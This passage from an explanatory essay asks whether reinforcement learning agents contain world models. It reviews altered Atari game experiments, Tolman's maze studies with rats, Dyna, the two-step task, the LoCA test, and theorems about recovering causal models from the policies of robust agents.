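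IMPALA's average over all the variations, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, was still above human level. "Human level" here means the scores of professional game testers on the original games, not the participants' scores.

### What each kind of change tests

Turning the player red in Boxing reduced every pixel agent to about the level of random play. The researchers also tested versions of PPO that receive object-based images instead of raw pixels. One version, which receives simple masks showing where the objects are, scored 96 in Boxing with either colour. In Breakout, its score went from 259 to 256 when the paddle and ball turned red, while ordinary PPO's fell from 391 to 4. The collapse therefore came from how the network recognised objects, as in the experiments with altered Breakout backgrounds, and provides very little evidence about models or planning.

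A new maze in Ms. Pac-Man changes the layout, although Delfosse and colleagues (2024) class it as a change to the dynamics. The agents' scores suggest that they had learned routes through one maze rather than how to get around mazes in general. But human players also lost about 37% of their score, measured against random play. The researchers suggest that the players may have been tired, or may have learned a safe path that did not exist in the new maze. Their lower scores do not show that they had no internal model of Ms. Pac-Man, and the same caution applies to agents.

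Freeway with stopped cars is a clearer test of the dynamics. DQN, C51 and i-DQN scored zero, although crossing a road of stationary cars looks trivial. The agents may have learned to wait when a car is close, which works in ordinary traffic because the car soon drives on. A planner with an outdated model might also get stuck, because it would keep predicting that the car was about to move and so keep waiting.

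A second version of the change makes the result harder to interpret. The cars again stand still, but in different positions, apparently at the edge of the screen. PPO scored 39 in this version, better than in the original game, but only 8 in the version that people played. IMPALA scored 11 in this version and 35 in the one that people played. Its 35 therefore doesn't show that it understood stationary cars, because it did much worse when they were in other positions. It seems more likely that each agent had learned habits that happened to suit one arrangement of cars and not the other.

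Stopping the ice in Frostbite is a simple change to describe, but it also had different effects in different experiments. The player builds an igloo by jumping between drifting blocks of ice. In the later experiments, every pixel agent almost completely failed when the blocks were aligned and still. In the 2024 experiments, which used a different version of static ice, PPO's score fell only from 313 to 265. Random play scored about 59 in the 2024 version and 7.5 in the later one, so the two were probably not equally easy.

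None of the 32 variations reverses the controls. The closest is a 2024 Boxing variation that changes the effect of the player's own actions by letting the player punch with only one arm. This made the game harder for both PPO, whose score fell from 91 to 2, and people, whose score fell from 0.6 to −12.8. At least three people played each game.

### Easier for whom?

The argument from simplification depends on the altered games being easier for the agents, but the human results show only that most of them are easier for people. Kangaroo without its monkeys and coconuts illustrates the difference. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her joey and can earn points on the way by punching monkeys. Agents trained on the original game often punch monkeys instead of climbing to the joey. Removing the monkeys removes those points, and an agent that never reached the joey in training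 has not learned that reaching it earns points. Such an agent could plan with an accurate model of everything it had seen and still have no reason to climb.

In 2024, Delfosse and colleagues checked this by also training PPO directly on the altered games for 10 million frames. The scores below are averages, and those in the human column come from people who had practised only the original games.

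| Altered game | PPO trained on the original | PPO trained on the altered game | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | −12.6 | 18.1 | −12.2 |
| Boxing, one arm | 1.9 | 82.2 | −12.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 456 | 2,228 | 6,149 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 0 | 0 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |

PPO easily learned to beat the lazy opponent when it trained against it, so the new game's difficulty does not explain its failure after ordinary training. In the altered versions of Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, PPO learned nothing useful even from direct training. These versions may be simple for a person who knows that the goal is to reach the joey or climb to the top, but they are harder for a program that has to find the first reward by chance. A score of zero in these games could therefore come from an agent that memorised a policy or from one that never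 found out what earns points.

The conditions also favoured the people in the 2025 experiment. They always played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes with the game, so some of their improvement may come from practice. They could keep learning during the 15-minute test, while the agents' networks were frozen and received only the last four frames as input. With only those frames, an agent cannot detect that a car has been standing still for a minute. People also seem to have been told about the change, since a screenshot of the instructions for Freeway includes the line "All cars are stopped." The averages are imprecise because only about eight people played each game, and the 95% confidence interval for altered Frostbite runs from 1,369 to 15,306.

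A fairer comparison would give half of the participants the variation first, without telling anyone about the change, and measure each person's first attempt. People might still do much better than the agents, since practice alone seems unlikely to explain a fivefold gain in Frostbite or Kangaroo. But their gains in the present data combine what they knew at the start with what they learned while playing.

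### From a wrong cue to a missing model

The Darmstadt researchers conclude that agents rely on shortcuts and do not reason about the games as people do. They do not claim to have shown that the agents have no world model, and even the Pong result, their best evidence for a shortcut, does not quite support that further conclusion.

The ball moves normally in the altered game, so an agent that chose its moves by predicting the ball's path from its position and speed should have continued to return it. PPO's failure is good evidence that it was not doing this. But it could still have been planning with a model that relied on the opponent's paddle. In ordinary Pong, the paddle's position nearly always matches the ball's, so a network that learns to predict the next frame could use the paddle to work out where the ball will be. A planner using that model would miss the ball when the opponent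 froze. The PPO network may also have contained information about the ball's motion that had little influence on its actions.

Success in an altered game would not show that an agent plans with a world model either. IMPALA's score fell by only three points against the lazy opponent, and the version of PPO that sees object masks fell from 19 to 12 but still won comfortably. The simplest explanation is that these agents relied more on the ball, and an agent can keep its paddle aligned with the ball without predicting anything in either Pong or Breakout.

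Object-based agents generally lost less performance. SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees built on the properties of objects, did best. Their performance dropped by about 20% overall, and by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. But PPO with object masks, which is also object-based, still fell from 33 to 0 when the cars were stopped.

The form of the description matters as well. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, trained model-free agents on lists of objects in 13 Atari games. Some agents received each object's position on the screen. For others, the researchers subtracted the position and speed of a chosen object, usually the one the player controls:

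relative position = position of the object − position of the player

When object positions are given relative to the player, an enemy five pixels to the player's right produces the same numbers anywhere on the screen. On HackAtari variations, relative positions cut the drop in score from 62% to 7% for a simple network and from 30% to 4% for a transformer, a network that can compare the objects in its input with one another. Subtracting the player's position adds no predictor and no search over future actions. Most of the drop came from how the designers had described the scene, so it could not have measured whether the agents had a world model. The Schema Network experiments did not include a model-free agent that used relative positions.

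An ordinary pixel agent lost only 7% in the same test, far less than the 2025 results suggest. But the figures are not directly comparable, because Derstroff and colleagues used variations of only ten games and measured scores from the lowest possible result instead of from random play. When they only shifted the whole picture, the pixel agent lost 88%. The agents with relative positions were almost unaffected because the shift did not change the numbers they received.

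HackAtari can alter only what a game keeps in memory, which mostly means switching things off. A newer toolkit, *JAXtari*, could support better tests of rule changes. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games as open code, so researchers can directly change gravity, enemy speeds or the position of a ladder. They trained PPO on 15 of these games, and its score fell under most changes, including simplifications. They warn that some changes alter the objective or the best policy, and recommend reporting changes to appearance, dynamics and reward separately. An average over all changes, like the headline figures from 2025, hides the differences that matter most for deciding whether an agent has a model.

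These experiments also lack the positive control that made the original Breakout comparison informative: a planner playing the same altered games. The 2025 paper mentions Dreamer, an agent that learns a model and trains on imagined futures, but does not test it, and the two 2026 papers report results only for model-free agents. Without that control, a low score cannot show that planning would have helped.

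## The view that adaptation reveals a model: tests from psychology and reinforcement learning

Because a low score in an altered game can have many causes, some researchers draw conclusions from successful adaptation instead. Suppose an agent discovers a change in one place and then immediately acts differently in another, which it has not revisited since the change. It could not have learned the new behaviour from experience in the second place, so something inside the agent must have linked the two. A world model used for planning is one mechanism that can do this. In the ring of eight squares, it lets a planner that has found the new wall go up from the start square, while a Q-learner still goes right.

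If the experimenter really kept the agent away from the second place, it is hard to dispute that the information travelled. It is less certain that it travelled through a model, because that conclusion requires ruling out other routes. Psychologists were arguing about those routes long before anyone built a learning program.

### Rats and blocked paths

The psychologist Edward Tolman used this kind of reasoning against the stimulus-response theories of his day, which held that a rat in a maze learns only to make certain movements in response to certain sights, smells and sounds. Tolman thought rats form something more like a map. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* (Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues, 2011) describes the maze that Tolman and Honzik used in 1930 to test this. Three paths led from the start to the food. Path 1 was the shortest and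 Path 3 the longest, and Path 2 joined Path 1 for the last part of the way.

During training, a block often closed Path 1 before the point where Path 2 joined it, and the rats learned to turn back and take Path 2. In the final test, the block stood beyond that point and closed both paths. A rat with a habit of taking Path 2 whenever Path 1 is closed would take it again, but a rat that knows the two paths share their last part should go straight to Path 3. Tolman and Honzik reported that their rats tended to go straight to Path 3. This is close to an ideal case for the argument because the rats discover the rule change (the block) in one place and show what they have learned at an intersection where nothing has changed.

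Martinet and colleagues built simulated rats that make the same choice. These rats learn a network of connected places and plan by spreading a signal through it from the goal. The signal weakens with each connection, and a block in the maze also blocks the signal, so the rats take the shortest open route. In a maze four times as large, simulated rats without an additional, coarser map no longer showed a significant preference for the right path. They still had a map and a way of planning with it, but the signal faded into noise over the longer distance.

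Tolman's better-known experiment is less convincing. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, trained rats to cross a round table and follow a winding path to a food box with a lamp behind it. After each rat had made five complete runs, they blocked the path and added 18 new ones radiating from the table. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 (36%) took the one that ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. Only 9% took one of the two paths closest to the original.

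Tolman and colleagues made this behaviour part of their definition of expectation. They wrote that for a rat to expect food at a location means that it takes the path pointing there when its usual path is blocked. By this definition, a rat that adapts has an expectation, so the experiment only has to establish whether any rats adapt. This leaves open what inside the rat causes it to adapt.

The lamp is a problem because a rat could find the right path by heading for the light. Tolman and colleagues replied that the light looked much the same from the paths on either side, yet only five rats took those. But Kim (2022) explains in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* that this reply also counts against the idea that the rats used a map. The neighbouring paths also led close to the food, so rats using a map should have clustered around the direct path too. Kim credits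 this objection to Gentry and colleagues, who repeated the experiment in 1947. None of their rats took the direct path, and 37.5% took one of the two paths closest to the blocked route.

Most later attempts had similar results. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) covers 13 studies containing 47 experiments with rats, monkeys and people. The subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments, preferred a path next to the old one in 32%, and had no clear preference in 26%. Duvelle and Grieves could not find any single difference in method that explains Tolman's result, and they mention that another researcher has raised similar concerns about the 1930 detour maze.

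People do no better than rats. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, tested people in a virtual copy of the maze. By Kim's account, four of the 20 people who could see a light at the goal took the direct corridor, but only one of 20 did so without the light. Since people can surely picture a few corridors and plan a route through them, their failure suggests that the test requires more than a world model. The new paths were not there during training, so even a perfectly accurate model of the old maze contains no information about where they lead. An animal can work that out only if it has also kept track of distances and angles. The 1930 maze doesn't have this problem, because the rats had already travelled all three paths.

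### A planner that misses a shortcut

Around 1990 the computer scientist Richard Sutton tested artificial agents on blocked paths, using a design called Dyna. In its simplest form, a Dyna agent is a Q-learner that also stores a model of its environment. After each real move, it corrects one entry in its table of values and records in the model which state and reward followed. Before the next move, it picks several past situations at random, looks up what the model predicts for them, and corrects the table as if they had just happened again. Sutton calls this planning, although the agent simulates between decisions and only looks up the resulting values when it has to choose.

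Sutton and Andrew Barto describe two test mazes in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. In the blocking maze, the agent first learns a short route around the right end of a barrier. After 1,000 steps, this route closes and a longer one opens on the left. The agent wanders behind the barrier for a while, getting no reward, before finding the new opening.

The shortcut maze makes the opposite change. The agent first learns the longer route on the left, and after 3,000 steps a shorter one opens on the right while the old one stays open. The standard Dyna agent never switches. Its model represents the right side as closed, and the old route still works as predicted, so nothing the agent experiences contradicts the model. More planning makes it even less likely to leave the left route. It occasionally moves at random, but it would need many random moves in a row to find the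 new opening.

Sutton's remedy is to make the agent recheck. A variant called Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus to the rewards in its simulated experience:

r + κ√τ

Here r is the reward the model predicts, τ is the number of time steps since the agent last tried that action in that state, and κ is a small constant. The longer an action goes untried, the more attractive it becomes, so the agent eventually plans a trip to the right side and finds the shortcut.

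Closing a route and opening one are therefore quite different tests, even though each changes only a few entries of T. An agent gets evidence that its model is wrong when it walks into a new wall, but it can walk past a new opening without getting any. An agent that misses a shortcut didn't explore, but it may still have a model and plan with it constantly.

Success in the blocking maze also needs careful interpretation. The agent moves freely through the whole maze after the change, so an ordinary Q-learner would eventually find the new route too. Only faster recovery would be evidence for a model, and many other things affect how fast an agent learns. To test for a model, an experimenter has to control where the agent encounters the change and where it makes the choice being tested.

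### Common and rare transitions

The two-step task does this with people, hundreds of times in about an hour. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011), 17 people each played 201 rounds. Each round began with a choice between two options, A and B. Option A led to one second stage, *a*, 70% of the time and to another, *b*, the remaining 30%. Option B had the opposite odds. At the second stage, the person chose between two more options, each with some chance of paying money. Those chances drifted slowly throughout the experiment, while the 70% and 30% odds stayed fixed.

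The informative rounds are the ones with a rare transition. Suppose someone chooses A, lands in *b* against the odds, and wins. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A ended in a reward. A planner values the first options by where they usually lead:

Q(A) = 0.7 V(*a*) + 0.3 V(*b*)

Q(B) = 0.3 V(*a*) + 0.7 V(*b*)

If the win raises the value of *b* by 1 point, Q(A) rises by 0.3 and Q(B) by 0.7. So the planner becomes more likely to choose B, although it did not choose B in that round. The full set of predictions is as follows:

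| Last round | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeats its choice | Repeats its choice |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeats its choice | Switches |
| Common transition, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switches | Repeats its choice |

These are tendencies rather than certainties, and people also tend to stick with an option regardless of what happened.

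People's choices showed signs of both model-free learning and planning. A reward made people more likely to repeat their first choice overall, as the model-free account predicts, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as it would for a planner. Daw and colleagues then fitted a learner that combined the two methods to each person's choices. It explained the data better than either method alone, with a median weight of 61% for the model-free part and 39% for the model-based part. In brain scans, a signal in the ventral striatum that researchers had linked to model-free learning also reflected the planner's predictions.

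### Habits that look like plans

The planner's pattern is good evidence of planning only if nothing simpler produces it. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, found through simulation that something simpler can. Their "reward-as-cue" agent treats the outcome of the last round as a signal for what to do next, and learns by model-free trial and error to follow four rules:

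- After a reward in *a*, choose A.
- After a reward in *b*, choose B.
- After no reward in *a*, choose B.
- After no reward in *b*, choose A.

These rules reproduce every row of the planner's column in the table. For example, if the agent chose A, landed in *b* and won, the second rule makes it switch to B. But the agent never predicts where A or B will lead. It follows a habit, which works because a reward in *b* is a sign that *b* currently gives rewards often.

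This agent's behaviour does differ from a planner's over longer stretches, because only the last round influences its choice, whereas a planner's estimates build up over many rounds. Akam and colleagues therefore tried a more elaborate habit, a "latent-state" agent that keeps a running estimate of which second stage is currently better and has a fixed response to each possibility. Its behaviour looked very much like the planner's, even over many rounds, and it earned about as much. They are willing to call its estimate a form of world model, but the agent can't use it to predict the results of its actions, so it isn't one in the stricter sense used here.

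They also found that the usual analysis can mistake a plain model-free learner for a planner. This happened in a simplified version of the task that made the difference between good and bad options clearer, as other researchers were doing to adapt the task for animals. When a model-free learner strongly prefers one option, that option is usually the right one, so common transitions tend to end in reward and rare ones in none. The learner then repeats its choice because of the preference it already had, but the analysis attributes the repetition to the events of the last round. Including the tendency to repeat correct choices in the analysis removes the error, which was tiny in the original task.

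This probably doesn't weaken the human results much, for reasons that Akam and colleagues give. The elaborate habits depend on a regularity that becomes visible only after the better second stage has changed several times, and people in these studies play only about 200 rounds. They also learn the structure of the task from instructions, which presumably encourages them to plan. The risk is greater with animals, which may train for thousands of rounds, and with people who practise for a long time. After extended training, a distracting second task no longer disrupts people's apparently model-based choices, and Akam and colleagues suggest that a habit may have replaced planning by then.

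Statistical comparison could distinguish the planner from the latent-state agent when both were fitted to simulated sessions of 10,000 rounds, but the differences were small. Experiments with real subjects have far fewer rounds, and the subjects may mix several strategies or use one that nobody has thought to simulate.

People with a good model of the task may also fail to show the planner's pattern because planning takes effort and doesn't help them win more. In the simulations of the original task, the best planner won 55.7% of rounds and the best simple model-free learner won 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choices. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) likewise found that planning brings no advantage in that task.

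A better answer to the criticism is to change the task. Akam and colleagues proposed reversing the transitions from time to time, so that A comes to lead mostly to *b* and B mostly to *a*. After such a reversal, the rule "reward in *b*, so choose B" usually leads to the wrong state. A planner that updates its transition estimates can adjust, while a habit would have to take into account both where rewards have occurred and where each option has recently led. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) applied this idea in a task where the transitions and rewards change independently, to keep subjects from relying on such habits.

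*Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) also uses reversals, but in its simulations a cue signals them. This makes the test weaker in one respect, because an agent that remembers the last cue could in principle manage with eight fixed rules instead of four.

Adding transition reversals to the two-step task makes it a test of how subjects respond to a rule change. In the original version, the transitions stayed fixed and subjects had to adapt only to changing rewards.

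### The Local Change Adaptation test

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, took their inspiration from the two-step task and designed a test that works for any reinforcement learning agent, whatever goes on inside it. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. The environment has two terminal states, T1 and T2, at opposite ends, and an episode finishes when the agent reaches either of them. In task A, T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2. In task B, T1 pays only 1 and T2 still pays 2. The agent earns nothing anywhere else. So an agent that starts in the middle should head for T1 in task A and for T2 in task B.

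Close to T1 is a one-way passage. The agent can go in but not out, so an agent that starts beyond the passage sees only the area around T1, whatever it does. The experiment has three phases:

1. The agent trains on task A until it has nothing more to learn.
2. The task changes to B, and every episode starts beyond the one-way passage. The agent can find out that T1 now pays 1, but it can't visit the rest of the environment.
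3. The agent trains on task B with the whole environment open to it. At regular intervals the researchers pause the training, start the agent in the middle, and record how often it reaches T2 within a time limit.

The third phase provides the score. If fᵢ is the fraction of test episodes that end at T2 in the i-th evaluation, and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations, then

regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) · Δ

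An agent that heads for T2 from the start has a regret of zero. If evaluations come every 1,000 steps and the fractions are 0, 0.5 and then 1 from then on, the regret is 1,000 + 500 = 1,500.

The researchers tried this on a grid of 25 by 4 squares with agents that store their values or models in tables. The results below are averages over ten runs, in thousands of training steps. "Ordinary regret" is the score of an agent that learns task B from scratch, without the first two phases.

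| Agent | Ordinary regret | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Full planning | 7.29 | 0.00 |
| Full planning, five times as many states | 32.98 | 0.00 |
| Weak planning | 10.25 | 1.72 |
| Weak planning, ten times as many states | 85.61 | 15.67 |
| Sarsa | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Q-learning | 68.25 | 39.52 |

The full planner learns a one-step model and uses it at every step to work out values for the whole grid. The weak planner learns the same model but updates only the value of its current square. Sarsa is a model-free relative of Q-learning, and the version in this experiment passes each reward back along the whole path that led to it. The extra states come from adding an irrelevant random variable, which imitates an agent that represents its surroundings poorly.

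The second row gives the best reason to use the test. With the useless variable added, the full planner learns task B from scratch slightly more slowly than Sarsa, so learning speed alone would not show that it plans. Its LoCA regret is still exactly zero, because it had plenty of time in the first two phases to learn an accurate model and could then calculate the right direction from any square.

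The scores above zero are much harder to interpret. Sarsa and Q-learning are both model-free, yet one has less than half the regret of the other. The weak planner with many extra states does slightly worse than Sarsa. Models that predict several steps ahead can also do badly. In a separate comparison, the regret was 1.68 with a one-step model, 24.87 with a two-step model and 34.77 with a five-step model. The longer predictions assume that the agent will keep behaving as it did in task A, but that behavior needs to change.

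*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* concludes that only the difference between zero and more than zero is informative, because the agent gets fresh experience from everywhere in the third phase. Its revised test therefore measures performance during the second phase and classifies agents only as adaptive or not. In one experiment with this version, three agents with learned models did about equally well on task A, but only one adapted, the one that used its model to update the values of randomly chosen squares. Another agent had the same kind of model but updated only the value of the square it was on, and it never corrected the rest of the grid.

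That agent earned less than Sarsa in the second phase. Sarsa kept walking to T1 for its reward of 1, while the agent with the model mostly moved back and forth without reaching either end, so it usually collected nothing. Deep-learning agents with learned models, such as MuZero, also fall short on LoCA tests. An agent can therefore fail the test even if it has a model.

Passing this test is better evidence, at least when the agent uses tables, because each square has its own entries and nothing learned near T1 can alter the others by accident. But a neural network uses the same weights to produce the outputs for every place, so training near T1 may shift the agent's choices elsewhere without any planning.

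### What a reward change leaves out

*The LoCA Regret* defines a local change as a difference in the transitions, rewards or both for a few state-action pairs, but its experiments change only the reward at T1. An agent could therefore stop updating its model of the transitions after the first phase and still get a perfect score. The test can show that an agent applies new reward information beyond the states where it learned it, but not that the agent would notice or adapt to a change in the transitions.

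Using only a reward change also lets in another explanation. Imagine an agent that stores two things for each square and each terminal state: the number of moves to get there and the first move to make. Take a square 11 moves from T1 and 14 from T2. With the discount factor of 0.97 used in the grid, T1 is worth 4 × 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 2.95 in task A, and T2 is worth 2 × 0.97¹³ ≈ 1.35. When the agent learns that T1 now pays 1, the first figure falls to 0.74, and it turns towards T2. It would pass the test by multiplying stored numbers, without simulating a single move. (An ordinary successor representation would probably not be enough, because it records where the old policy led, and from most squares this was T1.)

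Changing the transitions would distinguish this agent from a full planner. In the second phase, the experimenter could leave the rewards unchanged but put a wall in front of T1, with a time limit to end the episodes. The agent would learn near T1 that it can no longer get there, but its stored distances for the rest of the grid would be out of date, so it would still head for T1 from the middle. A full planner that had added the wall to its model would go to T2.

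## The mathematical case that adaptable agents must contain a model

Putting a wall in front of T1 would expose an agent that relies on stored distances, but a sceptic could propose another mechanism that copes with walls without simulating anything. Experiments can rule out such mechanisms only one at a time. Researchers at Google DeepMind have instead proved theorems about every agent that performs well enough, however it works inside. The first theorem covers agents that cope with changes to their environment, and a later one covers agents that can reach many different goals in a fixed environment. Both proofs show how to reconstruct the workings of the environment from the agent's choices alone.

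### Recovering causes from decisions

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes an environment as a causal Bayesian network, which is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The network predicts which events tend to occur together and what will happen if someone sets a variable directly.

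They consider changes called local interventions, which fix a variable at one value, shift it by a constant, or otherwise remap its values without regard to the other variables. An experimenter can also mix two changes, making one with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q. The agent makes a single decision and receives a utility. Its regret is the difference between the utility it can expect and the most that any policy could expect. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

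- The agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions, including interventions on variables it can't see.
- The decision doesn't affect any of the variables that go on to affect the utility. Labelling a picture meets this condition, but walking through a maze does not.
- No single decision is best in every possible environment.
- Whoever does the reconstruction knows what the variables are and how the utility depends on them.

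If the agent is optimal (δ = 0), its decisions determine the whole network of variables that influence the utility. If δ is small, they determine an approximation that may lack some weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to δ. This holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the payoffs but not their average.

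A made-up example shows how the proof works. A lever affects whether a gate is open, and an agent that can see neither has to choose between two routes. The short route goes through the gate and gives a reward of 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is shut. The long route always gives a reward of 0.5. The experimenter wants to find p, the probability that the gate is open when someone holds the lever up. Its true value is 0.8, which the experimenter doesn't know.

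The experimenter tells the agent, "With probability q I will hold the lever up, and otherwise I will hold the gate shut." The short route now pays qp on average. When q is 1, the short route is better (0.8 against 0.5), and when q is 0, the long route is better. The two are equally good when

q × p = 0.5

An optimal agent therefore switches routes at q = 0.625. The experimenter can find this point by trying many values of q, then calculate p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

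The same method works with the lever held down, this time mixed with holding the gate open. If the agent switches at about q = 0.556, the probability that the gate is open with the lever down is 0.1. Since 0.8 and 0.1 differ, the lever must influence the gate. We can infer this causal link from the agent's choice of route, even though the agent can see neither the lever nor the gate and the lever has no direct effect on its payoff.

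An imperfect agent gives a less precise estimate of p. If its regret can be as high as 0.05, it might switch anywhere between q = 0.5625 and q = 0.6875, which puts p between 0.73 and 0.89. For larger networks, the proof works backwards from the utility, recovering one variable's probabilities at a time. Richens and Everitt also tested the method on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables.

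### When nobody announces the change

The example works only because the experimenter tells the agent about each change. Formally, the agent's policy is π(d | observations, σ), where d is the decision and σ is the change. An agent that doesn't know q has to behave the same way at every q, and neither route is best at all of them. It will therefore exceed the regret bound even if it understands levers and gates perfectly. So the theorem does not apply to an agent that isn't told about a change, such as the frozen agents in the altered Breakout and Pong games.

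Richens and Everitt reply that known changes are the easier case, so an agent needs all the same knowledge to handle unknown ones. This is correct, because an agent that did well without a warning could receive one, ignore it and still do well. But the argument only supports conclusions from success, so an agent's failure after an unannounced change doesn't show whether it has a causal model.

The altered games also fall outside the theorem because it assumes that the agent's actions don't affect its environment, and moving the paddle affects where the ball goes. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, because they use the assumption mainly to simplify the proof. A more serious limitation is that the theorem requires the agent to handle many changes, and coping with one blocked passage or one reversed control meets only a tiny part of that requirement. Richens and Everitt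 expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal some of the causal network, but they don't establish how much.

The theorem also does not specify how the agent arrives at its policy for each change. If the agent retrains on data from the changed environment, the causal network must be recoverable from the original and new training data together, but the agent need not have contained it before the change. This is a mathematical reason to treat an agent's recovery after retraining as weak evidence about the original agent.

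### Adaptation as the mark of an agent

Richens and Everitt take their notion of an agent from Kenton and colleagues, who reserve the term for systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. Kenton and colleagues contrast such systems with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water effectively, but it isn't an agent because it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider.

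To turn this into a test, they distinguish each variable from its mechanism, the rule for how it depends on its causes. In their example of the mouse on ice, the mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice, and the probability that the cheese is on the right. The experimenter changes the slipperiness, lets the mouse learn about the change, and checks whether the decision rule changes. The experimenter then makes the mouse's position independent of its choice and repeats the test. If the decision rule no longer responds to the ice, the mouse had been adapting because of where its choice would take it.

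A frozen network generally fails this test on its own, so if it has to be retrained, only the larger system that includes the training process counts as adapting. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight rather than a loophole, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. "The agent adapted" can therefore be true of the larger system without being true of the trained network.

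The definition also requires much less knowledge than the theorem. With the cheese probably on the right, the mouse should go right if it moves as intended more than half the time, and left otherwise. A mouse that switches sides when the ice gets worse has shown only that it can tell which side of one half its chance of moving as intended is on. It may not know whether that chance is 0.75 or 0.95. Testing whether it does would take a range of mixed changes like those in the lever example.

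### Many goals under fixed rules

Richens and colleagues (2025) keep the environment's transition dynamics fixed and vary the goals. The environment is an MDP without a reward. It has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent observes the state fully and chooses its actions deterministically.

A goal can be a sequence of targets that the agent has to reach in order, where each target must be reached immediately, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a set of such sequences, where completing any one is enough. A goal's depth is the number of targets in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to a maximum depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

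Under these conditions, the agent's policy determines an estimate T̂ of every transition probability T, with an error of at most

|T̂ − T| ≤ √( 2T(1 − T) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where T is short for T(s'|s,a).

Suppose moving right from an icy square succeeds with probability 0.7. To recover this number, the experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways. It can take action a first and then have at most k of its next ten attempts at the icy move succeed, or it can take action b first and then have more than k succeed. The first action only shows which option the agent is pursuing. Between attempts, the agent must return to the icy square.

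| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | b |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | b |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | a |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | a |

An optimal agent switches from b to a at k = 7, so the estimate is 7/10. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the full transition dynamics.

Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, for which the bound on the error is 0.145 if the agent is optimal. At depth 201 the bound falls to 0.046. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.9) also has a bound of 0.046 at depth 2,001, so even an agent that performs poorly must carry accurate information to meet the condition for very long goals. An agent can know much less about rare events. For a transition with a probability of 1%, the bound at depth 201 is also about one percentage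 point, so the estimate could be zero.

The procedure uses only the agent's first action, chosen before it has seen the results of any action. The information therefore can't come from exploring during the test, as it can in the LoCA test or with a recurrent network that identifies new dynamics as it acts.

This theorem does not imply that the agent would cope with a rule change. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals. Suppose the lever and the gate always move together, whatever the agent does. The transition probabilities would be the same whether the lever moved the gate or the gate moved the lever, so an agent could reach every goal without knowing which was true, but it would need to know once someone jammed the lever.

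### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that only have to reach a target immediately after their first action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach each set of states, but not how likely that action is to succeed. The proof considers environments in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are, so an optimal agent's behavior doesn't rule out any value for any single probability.

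The agents in the altered Atari games look further ahead than this, in that they learned to maximise reward over many steps. But they pursue one reward and don't accept new goals on request, so the theorem doesn't cover them either. The essay *How much information does an optimal policy contain* therefore considers agents that maximise a reward attached to states, which it describes as a more conventional goal in AI theory.

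In the ring of eight squares, a fixed policy for one reward picks one of four moves for each square, so it contains at most 16 bits. The dynamics cover 32 combinations of square and move, so the policy can supply at most half a bit per combination on average. The agent's network may contain much more information about the dynamics, but these choices cannot reveal it.

### Optimal agents that wander at random

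*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions. The first is that the agent doesn't choose at random. Without this assumption, the dynamics can still be recovered if δ is below ½, though the bound is worse. The method fails at δ = ½ because an agent could choose between the two options by coin toss every time, which would reveal nothing about the dynamics.

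The second assumption was that the agent observes the state. Cifuentes shows that the result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. An optimal agent only needs to know which of the two options is more likely to succeed. After picking its first action, it can move entirely at random, because it has no time limit and will eventually reach the icy square as often as the goal requires. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing it.

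Cifuentes acknowledges that the result could fail if the goals referred to what the agent observes, because in a world where everything looks the same, the best policy does not depend on the dynamics. Penalising the agent for taking a long time might also make the theorem false.

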